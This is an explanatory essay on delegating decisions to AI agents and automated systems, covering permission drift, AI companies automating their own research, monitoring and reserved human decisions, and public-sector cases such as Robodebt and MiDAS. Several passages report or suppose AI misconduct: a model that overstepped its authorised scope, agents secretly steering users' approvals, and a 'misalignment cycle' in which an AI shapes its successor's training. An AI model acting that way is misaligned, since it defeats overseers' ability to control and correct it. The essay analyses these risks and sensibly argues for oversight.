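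In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the scope its testers authorised. It is reassuring that the tests found the problem and OpenAI acted on it, but less so that one of the most capable models yet built had the problem, since many people expected more capable models to be better at understanding what their users want.

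Nobody knows how often assistants overstep, because companies mostly choose what to report. One published figure comes from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which analysed more than a billion decisions that AI agents made in August 2026 while doing research and engineering for the company. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 of them before they took effect. That rate is low, but it still comes to at least 21,000 blocked actions in a month. At the same rate, an office assistant that made 100 decisions a day would be blocked about once every 15 months. The comparison is rough, because the work is different and the blocks include false alarms and leave out anything the software missed.

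### Permissions, confirmations and chains of authority

The most reliable remedy is to enforce limits outside the model. An assistant with no access to a delete function can't delete anything, however it interprets its instructions. The builder could let her assistant read and label messages but not send or remove them, and a company could let a coding assistant work on a copy of the company's database instead of the real one.

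Narrow permissions make an assistant less useful, so users feel pressure to widen them. In January the builder allows hers only to read mail. In February she lets it draft replies, and in March she lets it send them because she is tired of copying and pasting. By June it can see her calendar and pay bills of up to £200. She had a good reason for each change, but she never considered whether a program that reads strangers' emails should be able to spend her money. Permissions can also be harmless separately and dangerous together. An assistant that can both read private mail and send mail can leak what it reads, which it couldn't do with only one of those permissions.

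The gradual growth of an assistant's permissions is the best small-scale example of the drift people fear. Permissions that expire after each task would slow it down, but the user would have to grant them again every time. An easier measure is for the assistant to show the user all its permissions each time she adds one.

Asking for confirmation takes time. If the builder had to approve the handling of each of her 4,000 messages, at five seconds each, she would spend five and a half hours on it and might as well have cleared the inbox herself. If the assistant asked only about the 40 replies and record changes that she couldn't undo, she would finish in ten minutes, even at 15 seconds each. This is a strong practical argument for sorting actions by whether anyone can reverse them. A developer can also hold outgoing mail for half an hour so that users can cancel it, which reduces the number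 of actions the assistant needs to ask about.

Confirmation works only if the person thinks about the question, and inattentive supervisors often don't. The assistant also writes the question, so it can influence the answer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, cites a trial in which people worked with AI agents secretly instructed to favour one option. People chose that option 86% of the time, but the report doesn't give the share who would have chosen it without the agent, so the size of the effect is unclear. Still, if the builder sees only "Shall I tidy up old newsletters?", she is approving the assistant's description of the 2,600 messages.

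Chains of authority matter because assistants increasingly pass work to other agents. The builder's assistant might tell a second agent to remove old newsletters, and the second might tell a third to delete everything from bulk senders. Each agent does what the one above it asked, but the builder's original meaning gets lost. If each handover has a 95% chance of keeping her meaning intact, five handovers have only a 77% chance. The usual proposal is to stop agents from passing on more power than they have, record who asked for each action, and let only a named person widen the limits. A job that reaches a limit overnight then has to wait until that person is available.

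Tomašev and colleagues want "steeper authority gradients" for irreversible tasks, meaning a larger gap in authority between whoever gives the order and whoever carries it out. The term comes from aviation, where a junior pilot may not dare to correct a captain. The researchers warn that an AI agent may be similarly reluctant to challenge a request, because developers train models to be agreeable and follow instructions. A steep gradient makes it clear who decides, but also makes the agent less likely to question a bad decision. An agent that can refuse and report back, but can't do anything else instead, would avoid most of this conflict.

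To answer Greene's question, people can delegate some things without delegating everything, as long as software outside the model enforces the boundary. Within that boundary, the assistant still decides whatever they didn't think to mention. The builder can prevent her assistant from paying anyone, but if she lets it send replies, she can't list in advance every reply she would regret.

### Can people take the work back?

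An organisation can withdraw a well-designed permission in seconds, but this achieves little if nobody can do the work any more. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen during the examination.

In a 2025 paper in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI help, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

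| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. The drop of six percentage points could be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If AI caused the drop, the doctors may have become used to waiting for the software's marks, and still doing 47% of their examinations unaided did not protect them.

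The study can't establish the cause, though. Even with AI, the doctors found fewer adenomas than they had without it a few months earlier. Trials usually find that such software raises detection, so something else may have lowered everyone's results. Workload is one possible cause, because the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 and tired doctors miss more. Data from similar centres that never received the software would have helped separate the explanations. The study followed only 19 doctors for a few months, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It therefore can't show whether the loss would have grown, or what would happen to trainees who had never worked without AI.

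Pilots have used automation for much longer. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) had found that hand-flying also depended on recent practice, particularly control of airspeed. Neither study tested the pilots before they came to rely on automation, so some may never have been good at the tasks they struggled with.

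Digital assistants take over much the same mental work that pilots in Casner's study found hard, such as keeping track of a situation and deciding what to do next. If the comparison holds, office workers who delegate this work may lose the ability to run a project, even if they can still write an email. This is a guess based on pilots and would need testing in offices.

Losing a skill matters little if people can relearn it before they need it. If the builder's assistant shut down tomorrow, she would have a bad week and then sort her own mail again. A hospital can't make patients wait a year while its doctors relearn how to spot adenomas. Before delegating a task, an organisation could ask how long staff would need to relearn it and how long the organisation could manage without it being done. Where relearning would take longer, the regular practice that Bainbridge recommended is worth paying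 for. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, which costs an airline much less than having staff do slow paperwork would cost an office.

### AI companies delegate their own work

The companies that build AI have gone unusually far in handing over their own skilled work to it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". Taken far enough, this would lead to a system that could design its own successor without people. Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement and says it has not reached that point.

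In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least large chunks under close human direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked without people.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how the company got these figures. Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk in having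 AI evaluate AI work and the lack of a standard method. The speed of the rise may also exaggerate the change, because if many tasks were just short of the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement would have been enough for them all to reach it.

An outside check followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and mainly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that autonomous AI work would soon play a larger part.

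Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details would show rivals how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's word about the most important evidence.

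METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but disagrees about the company's early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. Companies that set their own warning thresholds and judge when they have crossed them have an obvious reason to judge late.

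### Which decisions stay with people?

Pistillo and colleagues divide the handover at AI companies into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. They think the companies have handed over nearly all of the work and much of the review. The companies have handed over the least in decision-making, where people still set the general direction of research and approve important steps such as releasing a model.

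The 26% figure doesn't support their summary's claim that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions, because a person still supervises and approves the work that Claude "leads". The better evidence is a single Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. A takeover of the major decisions is therefore a forecast, but the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a reason to take it seriously.

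The evidence on review is firmer. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a person. The software flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, so people read about one in a million or fewer. That ratio is not alarming in itself, because bank staff also look at only a tiny share of card payments. The risk depends on whether the software picks the right 50. It could share blind spots with the agents it watches, especially if the same company trained both.

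Companies also have a strong reason to remove the remaining people. The news site The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying that Claude's working sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If a share *w* of the time goes on waiting for people, removing the wait makes the work

1 / (1 − *w*)

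times as fast, which is five times for *w* = 0.8. Suppose instead that the company keeps the people and makes the AI ten times faster. The session then takes 0.8 + 0.2 / 10 = 0.82 of its original time, so it finishes only 1.2 times as fast. Each improvement in the AI therefore makes human approval look more expensive, and a company whose rivals have dropped it will feel this most.

AI companies also have a problem that the builder does not, because their AI may help train its own replacement, which an email assistant doesn't do. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which an AI with goals its makers didn't intend influences the training and testing of its successor, which then does the same to the next one. By the time anyone noticed, the company might have no trustworthy system to go back to. Nobody has observed such a cycle, but the possibility makes this kind of delegation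 harder to reverse than most.

Pistillo and colleagues therefore ask companies to name the decisions they will never delegate. These could include starting a large training run, deploying a model inside the company, weakening the monitoring of agents, and shutting agents down. Such a list gives an organisation a practical answer to Greene's question, because its managers can't foresee everything an AI should not do but can name a few decisions to keep for themselves. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which.

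Other developers reveal less. Saeri and colleagues studied large companies listed on stock markets. Of those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% publicly acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged the risk that AI might pursue unintended goals. The sample excluded several leading developers because they were not listed.

### Measuring whether a handover can be reversed

A list of reserved decisions is useful only if it holds in practice. Pistillo and colleagues propose several tests that would also suit a bank. The first is to plant errors, as airports do to test their screeners.

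| What to measure | How | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that get through | Plant known flaws in the AI's work and count those that neither software nor staff find | Staff may look harder if they suspect a test |
| Time to fix a problem | Add up the time from the AI's action to the warning, to human review and to the fix | Problems that trigger no warning |
| Independent judgement | Give managers flawed AI proposals and count how many they reject | Proposals that are poor but have no obvious flaw |
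| Broken limits | Record every reserved decision that an AI made anyway | Breaches that nobody noticed |

A company that plants flaws to test its monitoring should report both how many its software flags and how many its staff look at. If a flaw counts as found once software has flagged it, the result could look excellent even if nobody reads the flags. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws, its software flags 180 and staff look at 10 of those. The software has flagged 90% of the flaws, but people have seen only 5%. Companies have let outsiders test their monitoring software in this way, but none has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

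In one case OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Delays could be much longer in a crisis. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company that reviews 50 a week. At that rate, clearing them would take almost two years. Staff would surely work faster in an emergency, though nobody knows by how much.

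These tests measure whether people still have authority over the AI, but not whether they could do its work. To test that, an organisation would have to remove the AI for a while, as the Polish centres did on certain dates, and compare the results with those from before it adopted the AI. To have a four in five chance of detecting a drop like the one in Poland, from 28% to 22%, it would need about 820 cases from each period. It would also need a record of how well people did the work before the handover, which is easy to make at the time but can't be made later.

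A second test would withdraw the AI's access with little warning and measure how long a team took to resume essential work. The team would also learn which tasks nobody could do without the AI, and whether the old instructions still existed.

Both tests take more work as the AI becomes more useful. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that, on average, they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If so, doing 1% of their tasks by hand would add about 12% to their workload. The 12-fold estimate comes from informal polls and interviews and is probably too high, but the extra work would be noticeable even if the true figure were a quarter of that. A company could reduce this work by testing only the tasks its staff would have to take over in an emergency, such as judging from the raw test results, without an AI summary, whether a model is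 safe to release.

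## Who answers for decisions made by software in government and business?

When an organisation checks whether it can reverse a decision, it measures its own risk, which may be much smaller than the risk to the person affected. To a benefits agency that sends 20,000 letters a week, each letter is routine, but it may contain a demand for thousands of dollars from the person who receives it.

### Robodebt

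The best-documented example is Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and published its findings in 2023. Most of the following account comes from the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

The welfare agency had long compared the income people declared with what their employers told the tax office, and it treated a mismatch only as a reason to look closer. Each year, officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for precise pay records.

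Under Robodebt, the government planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. Software found the mismatches, and recipients had to explain them online. If someone didn't reply, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights of the employment period, often the whole year. It then calculated how much benefit the person should have received and treated any excess as a debt.

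The Robodebt scheme used a formula, not AI. The commission described business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action" (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*), so anyone who read the rules could have predicted what the software would do.

The formula was wrong because Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no income. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100. She reports her income correctly and owes nothing. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, and the software spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights.

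| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| What the software assumes she earned | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit the software thinks was due | She made no claim | A$300 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$200 |

The false debt is 13 × A$200, or A$2,600, which rises to A$2,860 with the 10% penalty the scheme could add. By the same reasoning, she would have qualified for A$300 in each fortnight she worked, but the software gave no credit for benefit a person had never claimed.

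Income averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people claim benefits because their income has changed. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that it works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Recipients had to disprove these debts. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Some letters went to old addresses. Other people logged in and confirmed their correct annual earnings without being warned that the software would average them. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of the people in the online scheme, had debts based on averaging.

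### How the warnings failed

Officials had known of the problem from the start. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and in February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal sent to the cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change.

Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won, because an average doesn't prove what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those people's debts but kept using averages for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had it finalised. When a recipient took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt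 as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on the method. A second court case forced the government to concede.

The government expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It ended up refunding A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelling A$1.751 billion in debts. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*, the government later agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval, and the inquiry found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

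The department could have tested the formula cheaply, because each year it had thousands of files in which officers had already checked people's real earnings. Running the formula on a few hundred of these would have shown how often it produced a false debt or got the amount wrong. These were the most suspicious files, so the formula should have appeared more accurate on them than on the general public.

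### The Dutch and Michigan cases

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused many parents of childcare benefit fraud. Officials initially estimated that there were around 26,000 victims, and the government has since recognised roughly 40,000. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill could lose the whole year's benefit. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

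Software played a different part here than in Australia. From 2013 the authority used a learned model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with high scores. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, found that the model treated lacking Dutch citizenship as a risk factor and that the officials received no explanation of the score. Much of the harm would have happened without the model, because people wrote and applied the repayment rule. There is no reliable overall error rate. Officials could have checked a random sample of applications alongside the high-scoring ones, which would have shown whether the score predicted fraud. They could also have asked parents for a missing document before demanding all the money back.

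From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. Like Robodebt, it could spread the earnings an employer reported evenly over time, in this case over the weeks of a quarter. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people had stopped using and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, so an alleged US$1,000 overpayment became a debt of US$5,000 before interest.

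The state later reviewed these cases, and IEEE Spectrum reported the results in 2018. Of 40,195 fraud findings that the software made alone, 85% were wrong. Of 22,589 findings that involved a person, 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 accusations were false. The difference suggests that human involvement helped, although staff may have handled different kinds of case, and a 44% error rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud. An official who phoned 20 people chosen at random from the software's list could have expected about 17 of them to be innocent. Michigan's Supreme Court did not confirm until 2022 that victims could sue the state for damages, and the state then agreed to a US$20 million settlement.

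### Hiring, insurance and dismissal

Companies also make decisions that are minor to them but greatly affect other people. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's hiring platform and employers rejected him every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 am, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

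In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit against Workday proceed on the theory that the company acted as an agent of the employers using its software, because the software allegedly did part of their hiring. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. The case continued into 2026. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but they mean that a supplier can't escape a discrimination claim simply by pointing out that it isn't the employer.

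The insurer UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that predicts how long a patient will need nursing care by comparing them with millions of earlier patients. One of the plaintiffs is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days against his doctors' advice, and his family spent about US$150,000 on his care over the next year. UnitedHealth says the program only guides its staff and does not decide coverage. In 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claims continue, and the case was still open at the start of 2026.

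The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's prediction. If so, the staff had very little discretion, since 1% of a predicted 17-day stay is about four hours.

Dismissal by software began with gig work, where a company can end someone's job by closing an account. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered the cases of several drivers whom Uber had removed over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the review little more than symbolic.

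Conventional employers now face similar complaints. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports claims by Meta employees that the company used biased AI tools to choose people for redundancy, and that the tools picked a disproportionate number who had taken medical leave. Engadget also cites a report that one in four managers use AI "often or all the time" to help decide whom to cut. These allegations and survey answers are weaker evidence than the records of the government schemes.

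### Choosing the options

Software that only draws up a shortlist can still determine the outcome. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 200 of them over 50. The software shortlists 50 people, only two of whom are over 50, and a manager gives everyone on the list an equal chance. The chance that the job goes to someone over 50 is 4%, although people over 50 made up 20% of the applicants. The manager made the decision and did nothing unfair, but never saw the people the software had left out.

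Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. Software that proposes the options can therefore gain real authority while managers keep formal authority.

Park thinks the problem is worse when a company rents its AI from a supplier. The supplier trains the model to follow certain values, and the customer can change the model's instructions but not that training. Park tested four language models on 20 business decisions with two options each, changing the circumstances to see whether their advice would change. Park tested one of the models both before and after its training in values, and it was much less likely to change its recommendation afterwards.

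Park also calculates how far a model has to move before its advice reverses. If it recommends one option with probability *p*, the distance to an even split, on a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, is

½ ln(½ / *p*) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − *p*)).

This is 0.51 when *p* is 90% and 1.61 when *p* is 99%, so a model that starts out nearly certain is much harder to shift. Some rigidity is desirable, because an assistant shouldn't recommend hiding a safety fault when sales are poor. Park recognises that tightening a model against bad advice also narrows the legitimate advice it can give. The experiments used invented scenarios and no real managers, who may ignore advice that doesn't suit them. Companies still have reason to check what a supplier's model tends to favour before using it to weigh the interests of staff against those of shareholders.

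### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People can fairly be blamed for harm only if they knew enough about what was happening and had enough control over it. An engineer who writes every instruction meets both conditions. But when a machine develops its own rules through learning, its maker can't predict what it will do and its operator can't fully control it, so blaming either of them seems unfair, and the machine itself can't sensibly be blamed. Matthias thought society had to choose between giving up such machines and facing harms for which nobody is responsible under the usual rules.

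A common reply is that the organisation using the machine remains answerable, because it chose to use the machine knowing that it might not be able to predict each decision. The law already makes employers pay for many of their staff's mistakes, including ones they could not have foreseen. When a chatbot gave an Air Canada customer wrong information about a refund, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800.

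Matthias's argument doesn't apply to Robodebt, since officials knew the formula and had legal advice that it was probably unlawful. Many people were to blame, but few faced consequences. The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), by the independent MP Kate Chaney, one had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, and the other had misled officials preparing the cabinet submission. The NACC cleared the other four and did not refer anyone for criminal charges.

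The Michigan system also followed rules that people had written. The Dutch model learned from data, but the officials who used it could have asked why an application scored highly, and the ruinous repayments came from a rule that any of them could read.

Hiring software fits Matthias's argument better. An employer can say that the supplier built the model, and the supplier can say that the employer chose the requirements and made the decision. Each may lack information that the other has. But this gap comes largely from how the two companies divided the work, and a court can close much of it by holding both liable. Mobley's case may show whether American courts will do so. UnitedHealth's staff may be unable to explain why a program predicted 17 days rather than 20, but if managers told them to stay within 1% of the prediction, those managers are responsible for that instruction.

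Even after careful testing, a learned system can go wrong in a way nobody could have expected. Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame in such cases. The organisation can still correct the decision and pay compensation, because neither requires proof that anyone was at fault. Holding the organisation answerable also makes it harder to shift the blame to the junior employee who clicked "approve", a problem Elish called the moral crumple zone.

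Compensation doesn't replace personal responsibility, because when a government department pays, taxpayers bear the cost and the officials who made the decision may lose nothing. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports a Robodebt victim's reaction to the decision not to press charges. In 2017 the agency had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning. An organisation that wants careful managers could put a named manager in charge of each automated system, with the power to stop it and a duty to answer for its errors. Doing this for Robodebt would not have prevented officials from lying, but it would have made it harder for each department to leave the problem to another.

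### Rights to contest, and how far they go

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions about people that software makes alone. Organisations may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly agrees. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

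Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations can try to avoid it by saying that a person made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have denied making any decision, while the lender would not have known how the score was produced. The ruling leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on a score, and a bank can obscure its reliance by adding a few other considerations.

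A second ruling, in 2025, involved a mobile phone company that refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complicated formula was not enough. Such an explanation would have helped Robodebt victims, whose debt notices didn't explain the calculation.

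In Britain, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant decisions by software alone in many more circumstances than before, with tighter limits for sensitive information such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them respond, get a human to intervene, and contest it. Supporters can argue that the old rule stopped harmless and useful automation. But the new rule makes protection depend more on people challenging decisions afterwards, and Robodebt showed that few may manage to do so, since only about 40% of people in its 2015 pilots made contact at all.

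California has a narrower law for workers, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 but signed this one on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on them primarily, they must provide human review, notify the worker and give access to data. According to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), a manager who approves the software's decision must support it with other evidence. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* gives performance reviews as an example.

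Requiring separate evidence is better than requiring a human signature, which a person can give without checking the decision. But a manager who knows whom the software has chosen can go looking for evidence against them. Suppose 30% of a company's staff have some criticism in their latest review, and the software picks 50 people for dismissal at random. The manager could still find evidence against about 15 of them, so the law would protect only the other 35. To protect the 15 as well, the manager would need to apply the same standard to staff whom the software hadn't picked, or judge the evidence before seeing the software's list.

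Workers also have to find out that software was involved before they can use any of these rights. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended in its *Report* (2023) that government websites disclose automated decisions and explain them in plain language. It also wanted independent experts to be able to examine the business rules, and asked the government to consider a body to audit such systems. The government promised to consider a legal framework and an auditor, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In March 2026 Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation.

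### What would show that a right to contest works

A right to complain corrects few errors if hardly anyone uses it. The share of errors corrected is the share of wrongly treated people who complain, multiplied by the chance that a justified complaint succeeds. If an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions, 10% of the victims complain and 90% of those succeed, it corrects 90 errors and leaves 910. Upholding every justified complaint would correct only ten more, while persuading half the victims to complain would raise the total to 450 at the same success rate.

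Organisations mostly publish the success rates of appeals, which are easy to misread. The health research group KFF found that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the treatment requests that private Medicare insurers refused in 2023, and that 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals thus overturned about 9.6% of all refusals, fully or partly. If all of those were mistakes and the refusals upheld on appeal were correct, the share of mistaken refusals is between 9.6% and 97.9%, because nobody rechecked the rest. The top of that range is implausible, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The overturned refusals weren't all necessarily mistakes either, since some appeals succeed because a doctor sends in a document that was missing the first time. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, but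 that figure also leaves out denials that nobody appealed.

An independent reviewer could settle much of this by rechecking a random sample of 400 refusals that nobody had appealed. That would estimate the share of mistakes to within about five percentage points. The reviewer would have to look at the original evidence without knowing what the software had recommended.

An agency could also publish how long it takes to correct a decision after a complaint, and how often it took money while a complaint was open. The royal commission recommended that Australia's welfare agency generally stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it.

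One person's successful complaint should also help others with the same problem. When a tribunal rejected averaging in one case, the department had the information it needed to correct hundreds of thousands of others. An agency could report how many other decisions it reopened after each successful appeal that revealed a general fault. For most of the time Robodebt ran, the department seems to have reopened none. The commission wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important decisions, which would let lawyers and claimants spot a pattern even if the agency ignored it.

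An agency can also estimate how many people with a justified complaint never make it. It could randomly send half the people affected its usual letter and the other half a letter with a plain explanation, a phone number and a short appeal form. Because the split is random, the two groups should contain about the same share of errors. If 2% of the first group complain successfully and 4% of the second, at least another 2% of people who got the usual letter probably had a justified complaint that they never made. To have a four in five chance of detecting that difference, the agency would need about 1,140 people in each group. At its peak, Robodebt sent nearly nine times as many letters every week as the whole trial would need.
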